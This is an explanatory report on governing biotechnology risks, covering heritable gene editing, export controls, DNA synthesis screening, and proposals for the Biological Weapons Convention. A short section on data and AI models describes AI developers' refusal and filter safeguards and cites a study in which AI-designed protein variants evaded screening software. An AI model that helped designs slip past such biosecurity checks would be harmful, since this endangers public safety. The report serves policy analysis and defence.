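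Inspectors would have nothing like fissile material to count. Metzl noted that they probably couldn't identify an enhanced person without a record of that person's genome before the change. The IAEA can look for missing plutonium because it knows how much a plant started with, but hardly anyone has a genetic record from the first days after conception. A country that tried to enforce a ban at its borders would, in Metzl's scenario, have to test arriving travellers' genes and question pregnant women, and he thought this would require a police state.

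Secrecy would not necessarily reduce the rivalry, because a government might wrongly suspect another country of running a secret enhancement programme. Soviet leaders reportedly made this mistake about American biological weapons.

### Is any government doing this?

The *Executive Summary* of the 2025 report by the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology warned of "genetically enhanced PLA super-soldiers", referring to China's People's Liberation Army. The commission was describing what an adversary could do in future and documented no existing programme. Breaking Defense (2025) placed the idea "at the very edge of plausibility", but also quoted the commission's vice-chair, Michelle Rozo, as saying, "This isn't science fiction." The commission also cited Beijing's declared interest in "population improvement", a phrase vague enough to cover ordinary public health.

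In December 2020 John Ratcliffe, then the US director of national intelligence, wrote that China had run tests on its own soldiers, hoping to give them "biologically enhanced capabilities". Snopes' *Is China Genetically Engineering ‘Super Soldiers’?* notes that he offered no evidence of genetic alteration. His wording would also fit trials of a drug that keeps soldiers awake.

There is better evidence of military interest. Defense One's *Weaponizing Biotech* (2019) reports that China's Central Military Commission has funded research on human performance enhancement since 2016. In 2016, a doctoral researcher at a Chinese military medical academy identified CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, as one of three main technologies that might make troops more effective. The supporting research looked at a stimulant and magnetic stimulation of the brain. Kania and VornDick, who described this work, concluded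 in *China's Military Biotech Frontier* (2019) that gene editing to improve soldiers "remains only a hypothetical possibility".

This evidence shows each side watching the other. Kania and VornDick write that American military projects seem to have inspired some Chinese research, and the American commission was responding to China's ambitions. The evidence does not show that any state is editing embryos for military or economic advantage.

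### Rules on cloning and inherited changes

The Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty, comes closest to what Metzl wanted. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only for "preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes", and only if they are not meant to alter descendants' genomes, according to the Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13*. The second condition avoids much of the argument about enhancement because it forbids inheritable changes whether or not they treat a disease.

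The Council's bioethics committee finished reviewing the article in 2022. It kept the ban and clarified that the ban covers research as well as treatment. The convention binds the 30 states that have ratified it, according to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe. Germany and Britain have not ratified it, but both prohibit heritable editing under their own laws, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing*. Neither the United States nor China is a party, so the treaty does not cover the rivalry that worried Metzl most.

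The United Nations has adopted only a non-binding declaration on human cloning. In 2001 France and Germany asked for a worldwide ban on reproductive cloning, but governments disagreed about whether to also ban cloning embryos for research. In March 2005 the General Assembly adopted the declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It called on governments to prohibit all forms of human cloning that are incompatible with human dignity. Britain, China, India, Singapore and South Korea were among the countries that voted against it. The dispute resembled the problem in Metzl's second objection, because the attempt to include research alienated countries with strong life sciences.

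In the United States, the main restriction on gene-edited babies is a roughly 100-word passage that Congress has added to its yearly spending laws for about a decade. It prevents the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that involve edited embryos. Hurlbut credits it with having "held a line", but the ban would lapse if Congress left the passage out of a year's law.

### The He Jiankui case

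In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to protect them from HIV. A third gene-edited child was born later. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received shorter prison terms, at least one of them suspended. The court convicted all three of illegal medical practice and found that they had acted "in the pursuit of personal fame and gain", according to Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019).

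The edit shows how blurred the line between therapy and enhancement can be. The embryos were not ill, and He Jiankui was trying to give them a resistance that most people lack. Kania and VornDick also mention that scientists have speculated the change might improve cognition, though nobody has shown that He intended this.

China punished He Jiankui even though his work might have given it a lead, which counts against the idea that governments will seize any advantage. It also tightened its criminal law in 2021 to cover the implantation of edited embryos. However, Defense One said it was unclear whether He had received government approval or funding, and the American commission called him "ostensibly rogue" and noted that he was already back in the laboratory. The case is weaker evidence that a ban can be enforced, because the authorities acted after He had publicised the births himself, and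 a government running its own secret programme would not announce it.

### Companies that want to edit embryos

In May 2025, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents more than 400 companies and other organisations, joined two scientific societies in calling for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. They said the technique was unsafe and met no compelling medical need. They also proposed stronger laws, no funding or academic rewards for unauthorised work, and restrictions on the necessary equipment and materials (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025).

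Gene-therapy companies had their own reasons for wanting restraint. Most treat patients' body cells, where changes are not inherited, and a scandal over edited babies could damage trust in those treatments. American chemical companies had similarly wanted to distance themselves from poison gas. The moratorium places little burden on companies that have no plans to edit embryos, and PET's *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out that it has no legal force.

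Patents are another private control. The Broad Institute, which licenses several leading gene-editing tools, told Undark that its written licences forbid using them to make heritable changes. But non-profit institutions and government agencies do not need a written licence for internal research, so these terms would do little to stop a state.

Several start-ups want to go ahead. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced a company then called Manhattan Project, the first to say publicly that it planned to create gene-edited babies, according to NPR (2025). Some observers thought the Trump administration might relax the American rules. In November 2025 the three organisations responded to such commercial plans by repeating their call in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025).

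Tie's company closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. She started another, Origin Genomics, which says it will work only in the United States and under ethical oversight. In September it was testing its methods on cells in New York (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). Another company, Preventive, has reportedly considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates. A co-founder of Bootstrap Bio has suggested testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras.

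Embryo editing is still unreliable. An edit may reach some of an embryo's cells and miss others, and a clinic cannot test them all without destroying the embryo. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reported in June 2026 that researchers had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. That month ISCT highlighted a news report that base editing, a newer method, corrected some mutations in embryos but created others.

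Even if embryo editing were safe, it would have few medical customers. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can use IVF and choose an unaffected embryo. A 2019 analysis of 19 inherited disorders estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year involved couples without that option. There may be thousands of such couples in sub-Saharan Africa because of sickle cell disease, but a start-up looking for wealthy customers has a reason to consider enhancement. At a meeting in California in 2025, Max Berry, a biotechnology entrepreneur, showed a slide that said "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement". He also suggested that a well-funded group could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. The organisations behind the moratorium estimate the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade.

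### Choosing embryos without editing them

Parents can already buy a weaker form of enhancement called embryo selection, in which a clinic tests several IVF embryos and the parents choose which one to implant. Nucleus Genomics, an American company, says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict traits such as height and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*.

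Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the company's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. If that is the average gap between the highest and lowest scores, choosing the top embryo would give a predicted gain of about 7 points over choosing at random. Many couples have far fewer than ten usable embryos, and with three, the same assumption gives a gain of about 4 points. The real gain could be smaller, because professional organisations question the accuracy of the predictions. *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (Komando, 2026) also reports that fertility doctors and geneticists urge caution.

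Selecting an embryo does not alter anyone's genes, so neither Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention nor the American spending rule covers it. The same test can be used for both medicine and enhancement. Ilic (*Embryo testing*, 2026) asks what limits to set now that clinics can learn more about an embryo than is medically useful.

In human genetic enhancement, families compete with each other. Fechtel argues in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* that screening companies pressure parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. Governments could agree to ban predictions of intelligence, but they would then have to control what laboratories, even those abroad, tell couples about their own embryos.

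## Which limits on tools, materials and data have been tried or proposed?

Nuclear inspectors can start with the few facilities that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. Biology has no equivalent facilities, so governments and companies have looked for other things scarce enough to monitor. They have tried controlling laboratory equipment, samples of dangerous microbes, made-to-order DNA and, most recently, data and AI models.

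### Export controls

In the early 1980s Iraq bought many of the ingredients for its chemical weapons from foreign companies. Australia then proposed that supplier countries coordinate their export rules, and in 1985 they formed the Australia Group, which now has 42 member countries plus the European Union. Its biological export control lists include microbes, toxins, large fermenters and some machines that make DNA.

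The group has no treaty and no inspectors. Each member writes the lists into its own law and decides which exports to license. If a vaccine company in Asia orders a large fermenter from a German manufacturer, the manufacturer must apply for a licence, and German officials ask who will use the fermenter and why. If they refuse, they tell the other members, which normally consult Germany before approving a similar sale to the same buyer.

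Legitimate buyers face paperwork and delay, and exporters may lose orders to suppliers in other countries. Neither China nor Russia is a member. The controls also miss equipment that a country makes itself or already owns. However, licences leave records, which can help investigators later even if the sale goes ahead. UN inspectors relied on suppliers' trade records to expose Iraq's biological programme.

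Iran, Cuba and other developing countries have long complained that the Australia Group's export control lists deny them technology that Article X of the BWC promises for peaceful purposes. Members of the group answer that Article III forbids them to help anyone acquire biological weapons, and that they refuse few export applications. The number of refusals may understate the lists' effect, because some buyers may never apply and some sellers may avoid certain countries altogether. India, formerly a critic, joined the group in 2018.

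In January 2025 the US Commerce Department went beyond the usual lists by requiring licences to export certain advanced instruments for analysing cells and proteins to China and many other countries. Officials worried that these instruments could produce large amounts of high-quality data for training AI models with military uses. The objection from developing countries applies more to this rule than to one about anthrax, because this rule is meant to slow a rival's progress in a whole field. It also gives Chinese companies a reason to build their own instruments.

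The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) describes export controls and DNA synthesis controls as the main regulatory safeguards against making harmful agents from scratch, but says governments lack the capacity to enforce them as the technical barriers fall.

### Resolution 1540

The Australia Group binds only its members. In April 2004, after the exposure of a Pakistani-led network that sold nuclear technology, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which binds every country. It requires governments to prohibit non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to account for related materials, protect them physically and control their export.

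Some governments objected that the Council was making law for countries that had no vote. Chyba called the resolution an "extraordinary experiment in Security Council lawmaking" and warned in 2006 that it could come to look like a hollow set of aspirations.

About 185 countries have sent at least one report on their laws to the committee that oversees UN Security Council Resolution 1540, and in 2022 the Council extended the committee's mandate to November 2032. But the committee mostly collects reports and matches countries that need help with those that offer it. It does not inspect laboratories, and a country that passes a law without enforcing it faces no automatic penalty. Progress has generally been slower on biological materials than on nuclear ones, partly because many poorer countries have few officials who specialise in biosecurity. The resolution is aimed at terrorists and smugglers,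 so it does little about a government's own weapons programme.

### Who may keep dangerous microbes?

In the United States, anyone who produces, possesses, uses or transfers a "select agent" needs government authorisation (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). Select agents are microbes and toxins that officials consider a severe threat to public health or agriculture. Federal inspectors visit the roughly 230 organisations registered to hold them, and the FBI checks the people who will have access. Britain requires laboratories to notify the government if they hold listed agents, and China's 2021 biosecurity law restricts work with the most dangerous microbes to approved high-security laboratories.

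These rules are expensive for the laboratories they cover, and some American ones destroyed their collections to avoid the burden. The rules also depend on trusting the people who pass the checks. The FBI concluded that a scientist who worked legally with anthrax at an Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001, although a National Academies panel later said the scientific evidence alone could not prove it.

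The remaining smallpox virus is the closest biological equivalent to a guarded stock of plutonium. Vaccination eliminated the disease in nature, and only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, may keep the virus. The World Health Organization inspects both. Most other dangerous microbes still occur in patients, animals or soil, so securing laboratory samples controls only part of the supply.

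Even for smallpox, lawmakers struggled to define what they were banning. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to make the virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law covered any virus with at least 85% of the smallpox gene sequence. Epstein and colleagues write that this arguably included the harmless virus in the smallpox vaccine, and DNA manufacturers feared that an ordinary order could implicate them in a crime. In 2006 the government's biosecurity advisers recommended repealing the law.

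In July 2026 the White House also issued a new policy on high-risk biological research. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, said the policy treats some categories of research as "too risky to pursue" and holds institutions and funders responsible for reporting risks. Such a policy governs both who may own a microbe and what scientists may do with it.

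### How a company checks a DNA order

In 2002 researchers in New York announced that they had made poliovirus without a sample of the virus, using its published genetic sequence and DNA they could buy. Securing stored samples was no longer enough, and attention turned to the companies that make DNA to order. DNA synthesis screening means checking these companies' orders and customers for signs of danger.

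Many of the largest gene synthesis companies follow a protocol from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), which five manufacturers founded in 2009. If a university laboratory orders a gene from a regulated virus to develop a diagnostic test, for example, the company asks for the institution's name, a shipping address and contact details, and checks the customer against government lists of prohibited buyers. Software then compares the DNA sequence and the proteins it could produce with the consortium's database of regulated pathogens and at least one public database of genetic sequences.

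Unlike most orders, this one matches something dangerous, so an expert reviews it and can accept it, reject it or ask for further checks on the customer. The company independently verifies that the laboratory is real and asks what the gene is for. Under the protocol, it can supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to genuine government, university, non-profit or industrial laboratories. The company makes and ships the gene if the answers are satisfactory. Otherwise it refuses the order, and under American guidance it should contact the FBI. It keeps its records for eight years, which matches the time limit for American prosecutions over illegal possession of biological agents.

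Customers may worry that screening will expose valuable designs, much as drug companies worried about inspectors. SecureDNA, a free screening system, encrypts both the order and the list of dangerous sequences before comparing them. This keeps the customer's design secret, along with the list, which might help an attacker.

Comparing sequences now costs very little. Checking customers costs more, because someone may have to look up a scientist's publications and employer. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the American think tank IFP, cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. IFP puts a typical gene order at $70–210, so for a new customer placing one order, the human check would add 7–20% to the price and the AI-assisted check less than 2%.

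In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed cutting these costs by replacing expert review with an automatic check against a preselected list of worrying sequences, which they would keep updating. This would have been faster but less thorough. According to Epstein and colleagues, critics attacked the plan in what the journal *Nature* called a "standards war", and the companies withdrew it within months.

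### How many companies screen?

Estimates of screening coverage differ widely because they count different things. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, estimated that the consortium's members hold about 80% of the world market. But Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, found public signs of screening at only 69 of more than 700 companies. The consortium includes the biggest sellers, while the longer list includes many small ones, some of which may screen without advertising it. Market share is a better guide to whether the average order is screened, but the count of companies better indicates how easily a determined buyer could find a seller that doesn't check.

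Screening also fails at companies that do it. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which most of the companies approached, including most consortium members, shipped material they should have stopped. According to IFP, specialists argued fiercely about the test's methods, but several unpublished studies support the general finding. IFP knows of no case in which anyone has used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, which helps explain why some companies see little need to screen.

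IFP argues that screening can work without covering every company. Its target is for 80% of companies to screen and for 90% to recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests. As a simplified example, suppose 80% of companies screen, each catches 90% of dangerous orders, and buyers cannot tell which companies screen. A dangerous order then has a 28% chance of getting through (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1). If only 20% of companies screened, the chance would be 82%.

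But a refused buyer can try again elsewhere. With three attempts, the 28% chance rises to about 63%. If the first refusal leads to an arrest, it stays at 28%. Reporting suspicious customers therefore matters as much as refusing them, but companies may hesitate to report because they want customers to trust them.

The argument depends on keeping buyers uncertain. IFP compares screening to hidden trackers in cars, which sharply reduced thefts in American cities even though fewer than 2% of cars had one. Thieves could not see the trackers, but a DNA company may want to advertise its safeguards. IFP's report was also written by employees of Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds work on screening, so they have a stake in the answer.

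The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which opened in Geneva in 2024, is trying to get more companies to screen synthesis orders. It grew out of a proposal by NTI and the World Economic Forum. IBBIS offers free, open-source screening software called the Common Mechanism and works on shared standards, but it cannot make anyone use them. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* concludes that companies, particularly outside the United States, need additional incentives.

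In interviews that IBBIS arranged in 15 African countries, researchers reported little or no screening by their suppliers, mainly because few of the countries had clear rules. Zakaria and colleagues warn that if governments demand the most advanced methods at once, small companies may give up. They recommend starting with a basic sequence check, a basic customer check and good records. An international standard published in 2024, ISO 20688-2, sets requirements for screening, but countries are free to ignore it.

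### From advice to law

The US government published voluntary screening guidance in 2010. In 2024 it told scientists with federal grants to buy only from companies that screened, but it let the companies attest to their own screening. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the 2024 policy with a stricter one, which takes full effect in October 2027.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test and approve the organisations that screen orders for synthetic nucleic acids. The health department, working with the agriculture department, will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, check their customers, and report flagged orders.

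NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that scientists who buy DNA from companies the policy doesn't allow can immediately lose their federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against a whole university. Scientists can check a public list of permitted companies, but IFP had warned against such lists because attackers could also use them to learn which companies to avoid.

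The policy applies only to people who take federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that this leaves out about a quarter of American research on human pathogens. The policy also depends on NIST, a small agency with a tight deadline. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will get enough money for the job, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. In the same article, Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but thinks the 50-nucleotide threshold leaves a gap.

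| Place | Rule | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal grants | Scientists must buy from approved suppliers | Issued in November 2026, with duties phased in until October 2027 |
| United States, whole market | Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Not passed |
| United Kingdom | Guidance for companies and customers since 2024 | Voluntary, though the government has named compulsory screening a priority |
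| European Union | Compulsory screening in the proposed Biotech Act, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue | Under negotiation, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Compulsory screening in a gene technology bill | Stalled over its rules on genetically modified organisms |
| China | No national screening rule as of March 2026 | Some large companies, including BGI, follow the consortium's standards |

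*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026), which describes most of these rules, attributes some of the American momentum to a rare agreement between the parties. Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the Senate bill in January 2026. California has its own bill, but *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, in The Scientist, argues that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to run and easy to get around.

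The EU's Biotech Act is mostly meant to help the biotech industry grow, but it also lists sensitive technologies and sequences that would be subject to controls. The EESC (2026), the EU's advisory committee for employers, unions and other groups, welcomed this list. European health ministers first debated the act in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*.

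China matters most among the countries without a rule. IFP counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, of which 33% are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the EU. Laws in those three places would cover more than two thirds of the companies. Mistrust between the United States and China makes it harder to share warnings about suspicious customers, although companies from both countries work together in the consortium.

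American rules can still influence some foreign companies. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States buys 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so foreign companies that want American customers have a reason to comply. One German company that IFP spoke to had adopted a better screening tool because its customers needed to qualify for American grants. The CWC's trade restrictions similarly made access to a market depend on accepting the rules.

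### Machines that print DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the user's own laboratory. Scientists don't have to wait for a delivery, but no supplier sees what they are making. Few laboratories have one so far, but IFP expects the machines to spread and to make longer sequences.

The 2024 American framework covered the sale of benchtop DNA synthesizers. The new policy also requires approved machines to run only jobs that an approved screener has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The EU's proposal includes screening and reporting duties for the machines too, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* says that modern encryption can allow secure screening even on offline machines, and recommends a certification scheme.

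Machines already in laboratories are a harder problem. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that the American policy applies only to new machines. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back. Enforcing a rule now, while there are few machines, would be much cheaper than modifying thousands later. Yet Joshua, Janika and Tessa of Sentinel Bio write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) that, as far as they know, nobody works on the problem full-time.

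They also report that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, because there are new ways of assembling DNA from short pieces. Up to five times as many companies make short pieces as make whole genes, and it is harder to tell what a short piece is for. Developers are working on tools to screen shorter orders and on a clearinghouse where companies could compare suspicious ones. Sentinel Bio, one of the main backers of screening, still supports it but says it would give the work a lower priority if screening became much less effective.

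### Data and AI models

Governments have occasionally tried to control biological knowledge directly. In 2012 the Dutch government told the virologist Ron Fouchier that he needed an export licence to publish his research on bird flu in an American journal. He applied under protest and received one. A court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds. Export law fits scientific publishing awkwardly because a published paper goes to every country at once.

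Some researchers propose sorting biological data by risk, roughly as governments already sort laboratories by safety level. Most data would stay open. Only approved scientists, working on secure computers, could use the small part that would most help an AI model predict what makes a virus dangerous. These limits would slow those scientists' work and make it harder for others to check their results. They would work best for unpublished data, since governments cannot recall the many virus genomes that have been online for decades.

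Developers of specialised biology models can also leave data out of training. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants when it trained its genome model Evo 2. But anyone can download the model, and users can train such a model further on their own data.

Companies that run general-purpose models on their own computers have more control. Anthropic introduced stronger biological safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did so with ChatGPT agent that July. Neither company had proof that its model would enable a novice to cause serious harm, but both felt unable to rule it out. Their safeguards combine training the model to refuse dangerous requests, separate filters that block dangerous answers, and action against accounts that seem to be seeking such answers. Some developers let approved institutions apply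 for fewer restrictions, because filters can also obstruct ordinary research on vaccines and disease.

The companies decide most of these details themselves, and their filters do not protect a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download. The rules are therefore closer to a company's own sales policy than to safeguards under a treaty.

IFP describes a study in *Science* which found that AI protein design tools from about 2023 could produce versions of dangerous sequences that DNA screening software missed. Developers have since updated the software. In laboratory tests, a few harmless proteins redesigned in the same way did not reliably keep their function. IFP does not expect that margin of safety to last.

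One proposal is to put a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* reports that Google DeepMind has shown it can do this without damaging a protein's function, in a proof of concept called SynthID Bio. A DNA company could then recognise designs from participating AI tools, but not from tools that don't add a mark.

IFP also favours a shared credential that would let scientists prove their identity once and then use both DNA suppliers and AI systems. This would spare legitimate users repeated checks and might reveal suspicious activity that no single company would notice.

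### Which comes closest to a nuclear chokepoint?

Made-to-order DNA is probably the best candidate for control. IFP and its partners compared more than 200 possible points of control, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and none of the others looked as promising. Most ways of engineering a dangerous virus require synthetic DNA, and relatively few companies can make it at gene length. An order is also much more informative than the sale of a fermenter, because the company can see which sequence is wanted and who is ordering it.

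Controlling DNA orders is still a much weaker safeguard than controlling enrichment or reprocessing. The IAEA measures nuclear material after it arrives and keeps checking that it is still there, but a DNA company can't track its product after shipping it, and a laboratory can copy the DNA. Someone who already has a live pathogen may not need to order DNA, so IFP considers pathogen collections about as important to control. Gronvall adds that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch. She would also put more money into vaccines and hospital preparation.

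Screening also does little to restrain governments. A country with its own DNA industry could exempt its weapons scientists or build them a private supply, and no foreign inspector would see the orders. Controls on DNA mostly help states and companies check on individuals, whereas the scarcity of nuclear material allowed states to check on each other.

### Do companies gain when every competitor must screen?

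A company that screens pays for a benefit that goes mostly to other people. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) points out that when screening is voluntary, the market favours companies that skip it. If a company spends $14 checking a new customer for a $100 order, a rival that does no checks can charge $14 less. If the law requires both to check, neither has that advantage, and customers pay most of the added cost.

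Companies that already screen therefore have a commercial reason to want a law. Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks have endorsed the Senate bill, according to Senator Cotton's office. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed a public letter supporting mandatory screening, along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). The AI companies gave up little by supporting the law, since it would regulate the DNA manufacturers and not them.

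AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that universal screening is good for American industry as well as for security. The European Commission makes a similar case for a single European law, arguing that uneven national rules raise costs and keep companies from competing on equal terms.

Companies that skipped screening lose their price advantage once it is required, and small companies may struggle with the fixed costs. If compliance costs $100,000 a year, it adds $1 to each order for a company with 100,000 orders and $100 for a company with 1,000. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large companies could shape the rules to protect themselves from new competitors. They recommend public standards and more independent screening services, so that a small company can buy the checks instead of building its own system.

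Competition helps explain why DNA manufacturers have welcomed regulation while drug companies opposed the BWC protocol. The protocol would have sent visitors into drug plants without removing any rival's advantage. DNA screening happens mostly on a company's own computers, and a law requiring it would stop competitors from undercutting the companies that screen. But the law would protect them only from competitors it covers, so an American manufacturer that must screen its exports could still lose customers in Africa or Asia to a supplier whose government doesn't require screening.

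## What could be added to the Biological Weapons Convention?

DNA screening helps governments watch private buyers, but it gives them almost no information about each other. To check on states, members of the BWC would have to add something to the convention. Since 2022, a Working Group of members has discussed what to add. Its last session opened on 7 December 2026.

### What members can use now

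The convention's only regular source of information is its confidence-building measures, a set of forms that members agreed in 1986 to exchange every year to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Each country lists its high-security laboratories, biodefence work, unusual disease outbreaks, relevant laws, any past weapons programme and its factories for human vaccines. By 9 December 2025, 117 of the 189 members (62%) had sent in forms for that year, a record for the sixth year in a row, according to Richard Guthrie's *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2025).

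Nobody checks the forms, and each country decides whether to publish its own. A government can submit a form and leave out a secret programme, so a record number of submissions is weak evidence of candour. Bhutan told the Working Group that small countries mostly lack the staff to fill in the forms, rather than the will. Russia wants to add questions about animal vaccine plants and about military laboratories that countries run abroad. Extra questions would make each form more informative but might reduce the number submitted.

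The convention has no organisation of its own, only a support unit in Geneva with four posts, including one that members added in 2022. The convention costs about $2 million a year to run. The OPCW has about 500 staff and a budget of roughly €80 million. The IAEA has about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of more than €400 million, over a third of which pays for safeguards.

In the 1980s the UN gave its secretary-general the power to investigate reports of chemical or biological attacks, much as Britain had proposed in 1969. Any UN member can ask for an investigation, and the Security Council cannot veto it. The secretary-general has no permanent inspectors and calls on experts and laboratories that governments have nominated. A UN team working under this power confirmed the use of sarin in Syria in 2013, but no secretary-general has yet used it to investigate a biological attack. Investigators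 need the host country's permission to enter, and they can investigate only the use of weapons, so they cannot look into a secret factory.

### A science panel and a cooperation fund

The Working Group covers seven subjects: peaceful cooperation, scientific developments, confidence-building, compliance and verification, national laws, help for countries that suffer an attack, and the convention's organisation and finances. Members also decided in 2022 to develop two permanent bodies, which diplomats call mechanisms.

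One proposed body would advise the convention's members on science. Up to 25 independent experts would write reports, and a larger group open to every member would discuss them. Temporary groups could study topics such as the use of AI to design viruses. The Working Group's chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, raised that topic in August 2026.

The panel would study technologies rather than countries, so it could not detect a violation. It could tell members which developments to watch, and it would help any future inspectors decide what to look for. Competitors would learn very little from it, since the experts would rely mostly on published research.

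Governments disagree about whether the experts would need to reach consensus, which in diplomacy means that nobody objects. Under that rule, a single expert could remove a warning that embarrassed the government that nominated them. Scientists more often record a disagreement and carry on.

The cooperation mechanism would put into practice Article X, which promises members help with peaceful biology. A steering group of up to 20 countries would choose projects, such as training laboratory staff to diagnose an unfamiliar disease, and a fund would pay for them. This could help detect an attack, because a country with better laboratories would notice an unusual outbreak sooner. It would do much less to reveal a weapons programme, because foreign trainers would see only part of a laboratory, with no power to inspect it, and companies would share only what they chose. The greater worry is that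 the training and equipment could also help a government secretly working on weapons.

Most of the argument has been about money. Some developing countries want every member to pay a fixed share, while Canada and Sweden insist on voluntary donations. The United States objects to accepting money from anyone outside the convention, which would exclude the EU because only its member states belong to it. The Netherlands replied that it probably wouldn't contribute if the EU could not, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Guthrie judges the mechanism by whether it attracts money that donors would not otherwise have given.

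Neither the science panel nor the fund is likely to be created without the other, because the countries that worry most about weapons tend to emphasize the panel, while poorer countries have more to gain from the fund.

### Visits by invitation

Some governments have opened laboratories to foreign experts without waiting for a treaty to require it. France held the first peer review in 2013, inviting other members to examine how it carried out the convention. In 2018 Georgia invited experts from many countries to a laboratory near Tbilisi that Russia had accused of weapons work. The visitors reported nothing that conflicted with peaceful purposes. Russia declined to take part and kept making the accusation.

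Invited visits can test a specific rumour about a site when the site's owner wants to disprove it. They are unlikely to uncover a weapons programme, because a government that had one would invite visitors to a different site. The commercial risk is also small, because hosts choose the site, usually a government laboratory, and can keep visitors away from anything valuable.

Some members regard such visits as a distraction from compulsory verification, while others think they show which methods work. A few delegations have suggested new practice inspections like those of the 1990s.

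### Declarations, clarification visits and a protocol

Most delegations agree that under compulsory verification, each country would first send information about its relevant laboratories and factories to an international body, which would check it for gaps and contradictions. They disagree about what should happen next. The BWC protocol that the United States rejected in 2001 would have allowed other members to ask questions and then propose a visit.

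Suppose a company declares a plant that makes 5 million doses of vaccine a year, but its published accounts describe equipment for 50 million. The international body asks why. The company answers that it is about to start exporting, and its government agrees to a visit. Inspectors could check whether the company had hired staff, applied for licences and installed packaging lines for 50 million doses, since consistent evidence of all three would be hard to fake.

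The inspectors could not prove what the plant had made the previous year or what it would make the next. A rival company would want to know that the plant was about to increase its vaccine exports tenfold. Managed access could keep the production method hidden, but the inspectors would have come to ask about the planned expansion itself.

Requiring visits only at military biodefence sites and the highest-security laboratories would reduce this problem by exempting most drug companies. But Iraq claimed that its largest biological weapons plant made animal feed, so such a rule might not have covered it.

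A new legally binding protocol could make declarations and visits compulsory and allow investigations at undeclared sites. It would therefore detect more than any other proposal, but would also expose more information to competitors. It would apply only to countries that joined, so a government with a weapons programme could stay out, although its refusal would attract attention.

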